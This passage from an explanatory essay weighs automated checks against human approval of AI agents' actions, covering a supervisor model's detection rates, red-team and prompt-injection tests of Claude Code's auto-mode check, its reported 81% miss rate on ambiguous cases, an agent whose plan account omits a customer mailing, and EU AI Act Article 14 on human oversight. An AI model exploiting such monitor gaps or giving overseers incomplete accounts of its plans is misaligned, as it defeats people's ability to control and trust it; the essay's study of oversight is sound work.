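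A run contained 17 irreversible actions on average, so a person who approved each one would face about 17,000 decisions in 1,000 runs. If 10 of those runs were going to fail, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's detection and false alarm rates would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 79 sound runs. A person could review these flagged runs properly, since there would be fewer than 90, although about nine in ten would be false alarms. These figures are rough, because 25 succeeding runs are too few to measure a false alarm rate well. The study used one simulation, and most of the failures came from small models. It included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

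### Should automated checks take over routine approval?

Supporters of automated approval can point out that Anthropic's check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and that it did not get worse over long sessions. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session.

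Outside tests give the check some support. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with invented harmful actions, and Anthropic used the results to improve it, reducing the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. In another test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the check can account for very little of that result.

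Critics can reply that most of these tests used clearly dangerous actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a stress test on ambiguous cases, the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

What counts as dangerous also depends on who decides. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. A more accurate check can't settle that difference, because what counts as safe depends on how much risk the people affected are willing to accept.

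For this reason, others hold that people must keep the decisions about purpose, values and responsibility. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that people define which consequences are acceptable and decide how far to expose the outside world to an agent's work, while agents do the routine sorting and preliminary review. Many supporters of automated approval could accept that division. Applying it is harder, because a question of values can look like a technical detail. Leaving out one field of a table seems routine, but it determines whether the shop respects its customers' wish not to get email. An automated check would flag the omission only if someone had specified that this wish matters.

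In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposes that an AI system ask for approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone, and make sure that the person understands the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. The system might have to teach the person some background and even quiz them. Schulman expects strong pressure to drop such a rule because it slows work down. He also worries that regulators would use it to protect jobs by keeping AI from doing things it should be able to do. Another weakness for plan review is that a quiz tests whether the person has understood the agent's account. If that account omits the mailing program, the shop owner can answer every question correctly and still approve the mailing.

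Critics of automation also argue, as Bainbridge warned, that people who stop reviewing routine cases lose the skill they need for hard ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* repeats the warning, though it favours automating much of the routine work. The warning supports routine approval only if approving routine requests builds skill, and the evidence that it does is poor. Anthropic's testers did worse as they saw more prompts, while the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after feedback. A few practice cases with feedback would probably preserve more skill than hundreds of real prompts without it.

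On present evidence, automated checks should take over most routine approvals of single commands, because people review these badly and the danger is often recognisable from the command. The case for automating the review of whole plans is much weaker, because plans involve more choices about what the user wants and none of these tests compared people with automated checks on plans.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

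Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
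- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

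Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action or set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch problems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that checking afterwards is not enough when an agent's irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In such cases, it calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where possible, and adjustable limits on what the agent may do on its own.

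These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

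Ben Green (2021), who studies algorithms and public policy, doubts that such laws work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of the agency that adopted the algorithm or the company that sold it.

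Article 14 addresses part of this criticism by naming automation bias and requiring companies to build systems that people can oversee effectively. But a warning may not be enough, and it wasn't enough for the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. This process would be slow, and it suits a benefits office better than a shop that wants to move its customer records. But a company that sells an agent could still provide evidence that oversight works by planting faults in plans and publishing how many its customers catch and how many sound plans they reject.
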